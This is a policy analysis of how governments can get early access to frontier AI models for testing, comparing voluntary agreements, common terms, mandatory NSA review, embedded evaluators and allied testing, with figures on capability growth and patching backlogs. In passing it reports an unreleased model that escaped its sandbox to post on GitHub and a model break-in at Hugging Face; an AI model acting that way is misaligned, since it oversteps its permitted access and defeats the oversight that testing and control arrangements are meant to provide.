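A government that has tested only some of the leading models may underestimate the threat. Suppose an agency has tested three developers' models but has had no access to a fourth's. If the fourth developer's model is much better at building exploits, the agency will advise hospitals and power companies to prepare for a weaker attacker than the one they face.

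This mechanism rests mostly on argument. Not having access to a version can change a tester's conclusions, as UK AISI found when it tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. But no government has published a threat estimate that proved wrong for this reason, and lacking one model would matter little if the leading ones were interchangeable. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, but he gave no measurements. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are Anthropic's, so the comparison does not show how a rival's model would have done. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview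 was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting known flaws, but that is a different skill from finding new ones.

Late access can also delay a government's warning of what a new model can do. In mid-October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), the search produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about $1.2 million in computing credits. An agency that gets access only at release would have learned of this ability only when OpenAI chose to announce it.

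Officials can also get a warning directly from a developer, without testing the model themselves, if the developer notices what the model has discovered and reports it promptly. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Days earlier Anthropic had published research on possible weaknesses in lattice cryptography, a basis of the new quantum-resistant standards, after sharing it with the government and outside cryptographers. It is unclear whether the agencies were referring to this research. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

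There is good evidence that defenders have little time to patch. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) describes a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, four days before it was publicly disclosed. Attackers later took over 24 firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. In November CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch a different flaw, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). A few weeks' head start would be valuable at this pace, but neither case shows that earlier access to a model would have provided one.

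Finally, an agency can rely too heavily on one developer. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). This loss and the Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude are firm evidence that a government can lose a supplier suddenly.

There is weaker evidence that following only one developer's progress would mislead planners. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of general ability. Its scores and release dates imply that OpenAI's models led from August 2025 through June 2026, except for 23 days when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. By this measure, an agency that watched only OpenAI would have missed little. But Epoch has not scored Mythos Preview, the model whose cyber abilities prompted the new US framework, so an agency that relied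 on the index for planning could have missed the most important development of the spring.

### How long officials would lack results

Leads on Epoch's index have become shorter. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Suppose a new model leads for 49 days, testing takes 30 days, and officials learn nothing useful until testing ends. If testing starts on the day of release, officials lack results for 30 of the 49 days, or about 61% of the model's time in the lead. If it starts 14 days before release, they lack results for 16 days, or about 33% of that time. If it starts 30 days before release, they have the results on release day.

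The share of a model's lead that testing would take up varies greatly. GPT-5 led for 61 days, so a 30-day test that began at its release would have taken up about half of that time. Officials testing Gemini 3 Pro on the same schedule would have finished a week after another model overtook it.

These figures assume that the version tested before release is close enough to the final one for the results to apply. They also exclude preliminary findings, which could warn officials much sooner. The highest-scoring model is not necessarily the most dangerous, since an index of general ability can miss unusual skill in cyberattacks.

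Epoch also counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Counting only clear changes would lengthen several leads moderately. Epoch measured the last lead only up to its latest data, and it sometimes recalculates old scores. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* noted that leaders now change faster but by smaller steps. If a new leader is only slightly better than the last, the old test results remain a fair guide. The 61% is therefore the share of time without results on one particular model, and officials may still know a good deal about the frontier during that time.

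### How much capability grows during a delay

If the length of the tasks that models can complete (their time horizon) doubles every *T* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) during a delay of *d* days. The table shows this factor for three possible doubling times.

| Delay | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
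| 30 days | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 90 days | 1.98 | 1.67 | 1.29 |

If the best model can manage 10-hour tasks today and that length doubles every four months, the best model 30 days from now would manage tasks of about 12 hours, and the best model 90 days from now would manage tasks of nearly 17 hours.

The doubling time is uncertain. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated it at roughly eight months for cyber tasks, but that was before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. The current doubling time may be closer to four months, though a few unusual models can make a trend look faster than it is.

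Real growth also comes in steps. A 30-day delay that falls between two releases may make no difference, while a delay that spans a release like that of Mythos Preview could mean missing far more than a 19% increase. The smooth curve averages over many delays, so it poorly predicts the effect of any one.

CISA obtained full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. That was about two months after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April. With a four-month doubling time, the frontier would have advanced by a factor of about 1.4 during those two months. The practical delay was probably longer, because CISA still lacked clear guidance from the White House when it received the model.

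### The defenders' window

Defenders with access to a new closed model can prepare until attackers have a similar open-weight model, which nobody can monitor or withdraw. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open-weight models are now four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If officials get a closed model 30 days before its release, they have about five to eight months to prepare.

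Only those with access get the extra month, so a hospital without the model gains time only if one of them passes on a warning or a fix.

A developer could also create the early-access period by delaying the release, which would change the result. Suppose a company could release a model on 1 January and an open-weight developer, working on its own schedule, will match it on 1 May. If the company waits until 31 January so that officials can test the model first, they have four months to prepare and everyone else has only three. The government would have had the same four months without the delay. It gains an extra month only if it receives the model during time that the model would have spent inside the company anyway. (If the open-weight developer learns mainly by copying a released model's answers, the delay would slow it down as well, and the loss to everyone else would be smaller.)

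The window is longer for some skills than others. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model that AISI tested, trailed by about four months on narrow tasks and nearly seven months on simulated networks. AISI warned that these results do not predict how soon open models will match the jumps of spring 2026. It also did little to bring out the open models' best performance, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller.

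Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, also intended for open-weight release, suggests that the window for some attacks is already shorter. It came out 100 days after Mythos Preview and could also finish UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack, though only once in ten attempts. It was much weaker at building browser exploits. When Hacktron asked models to adapt the PHP exploit to a new target, frontier models did so in hours, while the open models it tried failed. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones in general ability by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

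Attackers may not have to wait for an open model. They could break a closed model's safeguards or steal its weights, and a well-funded state could train its own. Defenders therefore have four to seven months only if the closed model's safeguards hold and its weights aren't stolen.

### Why access needs patching capacity

When a model finds software flaws faster than people can fix them, the backlog of unfixed flaws grows. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

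The backlog has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's reporting in November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. At this pace, another 30 days with the model would add about 6,000 findings and seven or eight recorded fixes.

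The public record understates the benefit. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched findings while its detailed ledger listed 202. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) pointed out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in 2026 by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. A company with paid engineers can evidently turn findings into patches much faster than a volunteer project.

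Volunteers do much of the work on software that governments also use. The security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, paused its work from 17 September to 6 October so its members could rest. Gascón (2026) wrote in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript software. If an agency sent such a team another thousand findings, it might mainly add to the backlog.

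Users then have to receive and install each patch. Developers fixed a serious, remotely exploitable flaw in the Linux kernel in mid-October, but at the end of the month Ubuntu and Red Hat, two major suppliers of Linux, still listed their systems as vulnerable. A researcher had already noticed what seemed to be scans for the flaw.

Most flaws never lead to a known attack, so the size of a backlog overstates the danger. Of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities by mid-November. VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. These counts exclude undetected attacks, but they suggest that defenders gain most from a model that helps them choose which flaws to fix first.

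Early access works better when defenders can also verify the flaws a model helps them find, get them fixed and test the fixes. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used the company's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. The team checked the flaws on real devices and coordinated with MikroTik, which released fixes. CERT Polska then confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had observed. OpenAI chose this success story about its own models, but it shows the work defenders must do before access to a model makes them safer.

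Congress may pay for more of this capacity in the United States. A Senate proposal of 12 November includes more than $60 million to fill critical positions at CISA, according to MeriTalk. That is six times the annual budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

### Is testing after release enough?

If early access is difficult to arrange and its benefits are uncertain, officials could test each model when it comes out. Few people seem to defend this view outright, but the joint test of Kimi K3 gives it some support. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings seven days after the model's release. If every test were that fast, officials without early access would lack results for only seven of a leader's 49 days, or about 14%.

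Testing after release also lets every government start on the same day, with the version the public gets. If a government finds a serious problem in a closed model, the developer can still add safeguards or withdraw it. Testing after release may be adequate for a model that is only slightly stronger than its predecessors.

A fast test gives a less complete answer, however, and the test of Kimi K3 gave only a partial one even on cyberattacks. The method is also weakest when an open-weight model brings a new dangerous ability, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. It does nothing about models that aren't publicly released.

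### The case for deliberate sequencing

Even if early access is worth having, there is a security reason not to give it to everyone at once. Each additional holder of a powerful model is another place from which its weights, a login or a dangerous finding could leak. If each holder had a 1% chance of a serious leak during the early-access period, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be 1% with one holder, about 10% with ten and about 39% with 50. Government advisers also have to consider theft from the developers. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* noted that hackers might steal any new method of breaking encryption that an AI company discovers.

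Thorough tests also require more experts than governments have. If the five developers with US testing agreements each released a leading model every two months, officials would receive 30 models a year. Testing each for 30 days would take 900 team-days, or about two and a half teams working every day of the year. The small American testing centre would learn more from spending 30 days on the one model that might cross a dangerous threshold than from spending three days on each of ten models.

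The remaining security argument is that the government should protect its own systems before many others learn what a model can do. In their December statement, the agencies said they expected cybercriminals and US adversaries to gain similar AI capabilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The administration therefore wants to strengthen critical infrastructure before these capabilities are widely used. Anthropic made a similar argument for giving software maintainers a head start through Glasswing.

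Requiring agencies to get access at the same time can also delay defenders who are ready. One agency may already have cleared staff and a secure facility while another needs two months to prepare them. If both must start together, the first agency waits two months without any benefit to the second.

### What sequencing can get wrong

The argument about leaks is strongest when few others have the model or when access includes a copy of the weights, which testers do not need. In the illustration, adding one government testing team to 50 companies raises the chance of a leak from 39.5% to 40.1%. Project Glasswing had about 50 partners by May, so excluding one experienced government tester from a similar programme would reduce the risk only slightly. No leak of a frontier model through a government tester is publicly known, although governments might keep such a leak secret.

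Officials cannot prioritize the riskiest models until they know which ones those are, so they need at least a brief look at every developer's model. The NSA appears to want this. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). A government with few testers has reason to test some models more thoroughly than others, but it still needs access to all of them.

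Securing government systems first is a reasonable aim, but in spring 2026 dozens of companies had Mythos Preview before CISA, which defends the government's networks, received full access. Giving US agencies access before allied ones also leaves shared software exposed in allied countries.

A head start also loses value if other people find the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, software for secure remote login, reported several cases of a researcher independently discovering a security flaw that AI tools had already found, according to Hackaday. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Garrity likewise counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. A government that keeps a flaw secret while it protects its own networks risks someone else finding it in the meantime, and this risk is growing as more people use capable models.

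### When risk should decide the order

Staggering access by risk is better than giving everyone access at once when a model has a dangerous new ability, a few organisations can do something about it, and their fixes will protect everyone else. If a model is the first that can reliably break into hospital equipment, the manufacturers and a small team of testers should get it before hundreds of agencies do. Giving it to the other agencies at that point would do little good and would create more chances of a leak.

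A short screening test of every model would give officials evidence for deciding which models need a full test. If screening takes two days per model, and a third of the 30 models released each year then need a full 30-day test, the work would take 360 days. One well-staffed team could just about do that in a year, while testing every model in full would require two and a half teams. The screening would have to cover hacking ability, biological risks and other dangers.

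Uniform access is better when a model's capability is already available elsewhere, because restricting access then does little to contain it. It also suits tests meant mainly to compare developers. Others should not have to wait for access if the first recipients cannot fix the problems they find.

The wait also has to be short compared with the time defenders have to prepare, which is the four to seven months before an open-weight model catches up. A 90-day delay would use up between two-fifths and three-quarters of that time, and could leave an agency little more than a month to prepare.

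## What are the options for coordinating access, and what does each cost?

Governments have five main options. They can keep the separate voluntary agreements, set common minimum terms, make review compulsory, rely on outside evaluators who work inside the companies, or share the testing with allies. A good arrangement would cover every important developer, give access early and produce results that officials can compare. It would also keep models and test methods from leaking, create little work or delay for developers, and leave officials little room to favour one company over another.

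The table shows how the options rate on these six tests. The ratings are judgements based on how each option would work, because no government has tried them side by side.

| Option | Developers covered | Earliness | Comparability | Secrecy of models and methods | Burden and delay | Resistance to political favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate voluntary agreements | Five; Meta has no known agreement | Each developer decides | Low | Good | Low | Weak, because terms are private |
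| Common minimum terms | Those that sign | 30 days before any outside release | High | Good if testers never copy closed weights | Moderate | Fairly strong if the terms are public |
| Mandatory review | All developers of covered models under US jurisdiction | Before release | High if the regulations fix the version and tests | Good, but little outside scrutiny | High: 30 to 60 days | Depends on published rules and a right of appeal |
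| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to take part | Earliest: can begin during training and internal use | Low, unless one team works at several companies | Outsiders see many company secrets | Little delay, steady staff time | Good against officials, weaker against the company |
| Joint allied testing | Those whose models both governments receive | As early as the later government gets access | High with a shared protocol | More people handle each model | Low if the tests run in parallel | Fairly strong, because a second government can disagree |

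### Separate agreements

Keeping the present agreements would disrupt developers the least. Each company can negotiate terms that suit its products, and it may privately show officials things it would not promise in a standard contract, such as a model's raw reasoning. The Commerce Department's testing centre can also sign up a new company without waiting for the others to agree.

However, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects that assessments under Executive Order 14409 may build on the centre's existing evaluations. If so, a weak agreement with one developer could leave a gap in the classified review as well.

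Private terms also make favouritism hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but warned that the administration could use its vague criteria against companies it is in conflict with, according to The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Separate contracts carry the same risk, because a company on bad terms with the White House could get a worse contract than its rivals without outsiders knowing.

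### Common minimum terms

Under a common minimum, each developer could still offer more than the terms require, but none could offer less. The terms might read as follows:

1. **Notice.** The developer tells the testing centre at least 60 days before it plans to release a model to anyone outside the company, and reports any change of date.
2. **Time.** Access begins at least 30 days before that release. The centre screens the model for two days and stops there if it finds no reason to continue.
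3. **Version.** The developer supplies the version customers will get and a helpful-only version with the classifiers off. It labels every checkpoint and freezes the final one for the last five working days.
4. **Depth.** Testers can run as many queries as their tests need, read the raw chain of thought and fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. They do not receive a copy of the weights. The developer also shares its own test results.
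5. **Test set.** The centre runs the same core tests on every model, with the same harness and budgets, and chooses them before it sees any results. It can add other tests.
6. **Lost time.** If a safety problem interrupts testing, the developer restores the lost days, up to ten.
7. **Use and disclosure.** Officials use the model only for evaluation and do not show one developer's results to another. Once a year the centre publishes how much notice and access each developer gave.

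Small developers would need lighter terms. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. A company below that line could be required only to give notice and undergo the two-day screening, with the centre supplying the staff and computing power. Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, so the lighter terms should reduce a small company's work without exempting its models. If the screening found a serious ability, the full terms would apply.

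Small companies would also need to know whether the terms cover them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says this is hard to predict because the order's criteria are classified. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough screen based on computing power or capability, much as hardware export controls use processor speed. Officials would have to update the screen often, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power.

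For open-weight models, the relevant date is the day the developer publishes the weights. The developer could give the centre the final weights 30 days earlier and lose little secrecy, because it is about to publish them. It would not have to prepare a helpful-only version, because testers who hold the weights can train away the refusals themselves. If a foreign developer did not sign, the centre could download its model on release day and run the same core tests.

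Some material for a shared test set already exists. In July, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). In October, the data company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from a partnership with the testing centre (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

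The delay would vary by company. A developer that already spends a month on final tests could run them alongside the government's and lose almost no time, while one that would otherwise launch as soon as training ended could lose the full 30 days. A minimum can also become the norm, so a company that now gives officials six weeks might cut that to 30 days. As long as the terms are voluntary, any developer, including Meta, can decline them.

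### Mandatory review and the American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026, after Gottheimer announced it on 18 September. As MeriTalk describes the bill, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans.

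The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could extend the review once by another 30. It would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a broader range of risks than the executive order's cyber threshold covers. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway.

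That last provision prevents officials from blocking a model by never finishing the review. It also means an overworked team could let a dangerous model through by default. The agency would probably use its extension often. The number of reviews would depend on what counts as a substantial modification. If every new version counted, a developer that released one every two months would have a model under review at least half the time.

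#### Arguments for and against

Gottheimer mainly argues that not all companies can be relied on to volunteer. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) called the order a step in the right direction that "lacks real teeth". He credited Anthropic's handling of Mythos as an example of good actors working with the government, but did not trust that this would always be the norm. In November he added that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. He is right about clearances for classified tests, but capacity is also a problem for the government, at least at the Commerce Department's small centre, and the bill would succeed only if the NSA had enough testers.

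Industry groups argued for voluntary review in June, when Trump signed the order. Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for large software and AI companies, praised the order's voluntary, phased approach. Tyler Saltsman, chief executive of EdgeRunner AI, thought a voluntary process could help the government learn about new capabilities without slowing innovation, TechTarget reported. Both argued from the industry's interests, but their concern about delay is valid. A month's wait could mean lost sales, and defenders outside government would also have to wait.

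Another objection concerns civil liberties. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish criteria or leave records that courts and independent experts can examine. Its criticism of an intelligence agency judging models in secret would be stronger if the agency's recommendations were binding. The bill would partly address this because the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and agencies normally publish draft regulations for comment. A developer would still need a way to challenge a classified finding about its own model.

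Another bill would give officials less discretion. The government could stop a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or injury to more than 50 people, according to Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian account of a Reuters story. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge for the order. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill contained ideas the company had proposed earlier in the year. A court is harder for a White House to pressure than an agency, but it may be slower. The model may also have already been released by the time a danger is imminent.

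U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would instead have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

#### Prospects

The American AI Security Act went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. It is very unlikely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Even the 11 bills that Obernolte and Trahan split off from their Great American AI Act have moved slowly. Several cleared the House science committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

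The next Congress may be more open to mandatory review. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump's order disclaims mandatory review, and if he vetoed a bill requiring it, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. With every member voting, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

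### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could monitor its safety practices. Anthropic would start on its own by giving the team desks, access badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman soon committed OpenAI to the same, according to the Associated Press story carried by New Jersey 101.5, *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

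Placing evaluators in developers' offices offers the earliest access. An evaluator in OpenAI's office could have learned within days about the unreleased model that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub. The evaluator could also see whether staff followed their own rules, which a test of the finished model cannot show.

Governments would not automatically see the results. The pledges, as reported, cover what evaluators may see but do not require anyone to inform officials. An evaluator could publish a report, but a confidentiality agreement might keep the most useful details out of it. Officials would need a contract clause or a law requiring disclosure. The bill that Mehr News described would require an evaluator who found an immediate danger to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the evaluation.

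The Great American AI Act draft would set up a more formal version. The Commerce Department's centre would certify "independent verification organizations", and each large developer would have to hire one to check that the developer followed its own safety framework, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Trahan's office says developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the centre within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials would then learn about serious failures that happen while developers use their models internally. These provisions are now in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan is reworking and may advance without Obernolte.

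The main weakness of outside evaluation is that evaluators may not be independent. They depend on the companies for access and may have conflicts of interest, and no uniform rules protect them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The bill in the Mehr News account would let companies pay their evaluators if the fee did not depend on the outcome, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

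The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies would no longer choose and pay the people who assess them. If that body sent the same team to several companies, the team could also compare them. But the team would know several rivals' secrets, so the companies would want strict limits on what information it could take from one to another.

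### Joint testing by allied institutes

Britain and the United States have already jointly tested Fable 5 and Kimi K3, so a standing arrangement would mainly make such testing dependable instead of occasional. Their institutes could either run the same tests and share the results or divide the work.

Institutes that run the same tests can pool their results to get more reliable estimates. If UK AISI's simulated attack needs about 42 attempts per model to separate two strong models, two institutes could each run 21 per model and combine them, but only if they used the same checkpoint, harness and budget. Otherwise the results may not be comparable, as with the mismatched ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2.

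Dividing the work saves more time. The American institute could test cyber abilities and the British institute biology, each using the tests it knows best. But neither would check the other's findings, so an error in the British biology test would carry over into American policy. If each institute repeated a few of the other's tests, they would catch some of these errors without doubling the work.

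An agreement would also have to survive a change of attitude in Washington. The Commerce Department could grant named allied institutes a standing licence, so that an export order like the one in June would not cut them off in the middle of a test. In return, Britain would have to promise not to use the models for other purposes or pass on findings without permission. The draft Great American AI Act would have American officials form coalitions with like-minded governments on AI standards and share cybersecurity practices, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. This would be of limited help, because shared standards do not give allies access to models for testing.

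### Independent assessors for the existing order

In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes to the present framework. Both would leave review voluntary.

One proposal would bring in assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which universities and non-profits run for the government. It names MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres to assess models, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, divides the work in a similar way.

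This would address the problem that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers for money, but they do depend on their government sponsors. An assessor that the Pentagon designates may not look very independent to a company in Anthropic's position. The federation accepts that an extra step takes time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

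Under the other change, NIST would consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rejected applicant could then compare itself with the criteria, and the partners' names could stay secret.

### What the White House accord adds

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and covers how the companies supervise themselves (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It has four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, has an internal team check that the controls work, has an outside auditor or evaluator check them again, and sends both sets of findings to an independent committee of its board.

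According to CNA (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to two deadlines for the controls themselves, in addition to those for the internal team, the auditor and the board review. By 31 December 2026 they are to announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and by 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls. The signatories had four weeks to hire an auditor for work that few firms have done before.

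The accord could reduce accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but it does not give officials access to models. An auditor can confirm that a company watches its model closely without telling the NSA whether that model can break into a power station. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so six satisfactory audits could rest on six different standards. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They could also use those meetings to agree on common terms for government testing, although the plan does not include this.

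Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to have the same outsiders serve as both accord auditors and embedded evaluators, since the accord allows either an auditor or an evaluator. This would avoid some duplicate work, but the board committee would then depend on one group for everything it learned from outside the company.

### Combining the options

Common minimum terms are compatible with all the other options. The Commerce Department could write them into its existing agreements, Congress could make them the content of a compulsory review, and allied institutes would need something like them before they could pool results. Embedded evaluators would cover the months before the 60-day notice arrives. The hardest options to combine are mandatory NSA review and allied testing, because the NSA might classify what it learns. A law would need to explicitly allow allied testers to have the same model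 and see the results.

Suppose two developers plan to release covered models to trusted partners in March 2027, A on the 1st and B on the 15th, and the government has one testing team. The 30-day window before release opens on 30 January for A and 13 February for B. A full test takes a week to set up, 16 days to run and a week to write up, so the team needs 60 days for both tests. It has only 44 days between the opening of A's window and B's release.

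| Arrangement | Days of testing for A | Days of testing for B | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team finishes A, then starts B | 16 | 0 | None |
| The team splits the 16 days when the windows overlap | 8 | 8 | None |
| The same split, with most of the set-up done in advance | 13 | 13 | None |
| Full tests one after the other, with B held back | 16 | 16 | 16 days for B |
| Two teams | 16 | 16 | None |

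With separate agreements and no duty to give notice, the team might learn of B's plans only after starting on A. If it finished A first, it would have 14 days for B, and setting up and writing the report would take all of them. Splitting the overlap would give each model 22 days, including eight for testing.

With common terms, the team would know both dates by 14 January and could prepare one test environment for both models. If sharing the environment cut set-up from seven days to two, each model would get 13 days of testing. The two-day screening could also show that one model should get most of the testing time.

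Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA could extend its review and test B in full by 31 March. B would launch 16 days late only because its rival was ahead in the queue. If officials could decide case by case who waits, they could favour a company without refusing any model. A published rule would make this harder. For instance, it could require the NSA to test the model with the earlier notice first, unless screening shows that the other model is more dangerous.

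A second team would remove the conflict. It could come from UK AISI or from one of the research centres that the Federation of American Scientists names. If each team took one model, the work would be simple but A and B would be harder to compare. The teams could instead divide the subjects, with the Americans testing both models for cyber abilities and the British testing both for biology. Each team would then spend 22 days on each model, including eight days of testing. This would use exactly the 44 days available and still give each model 16 days of testing in all. However, it would require a second set-up and a second report for each model, and both governments would need A's model by 30 January.
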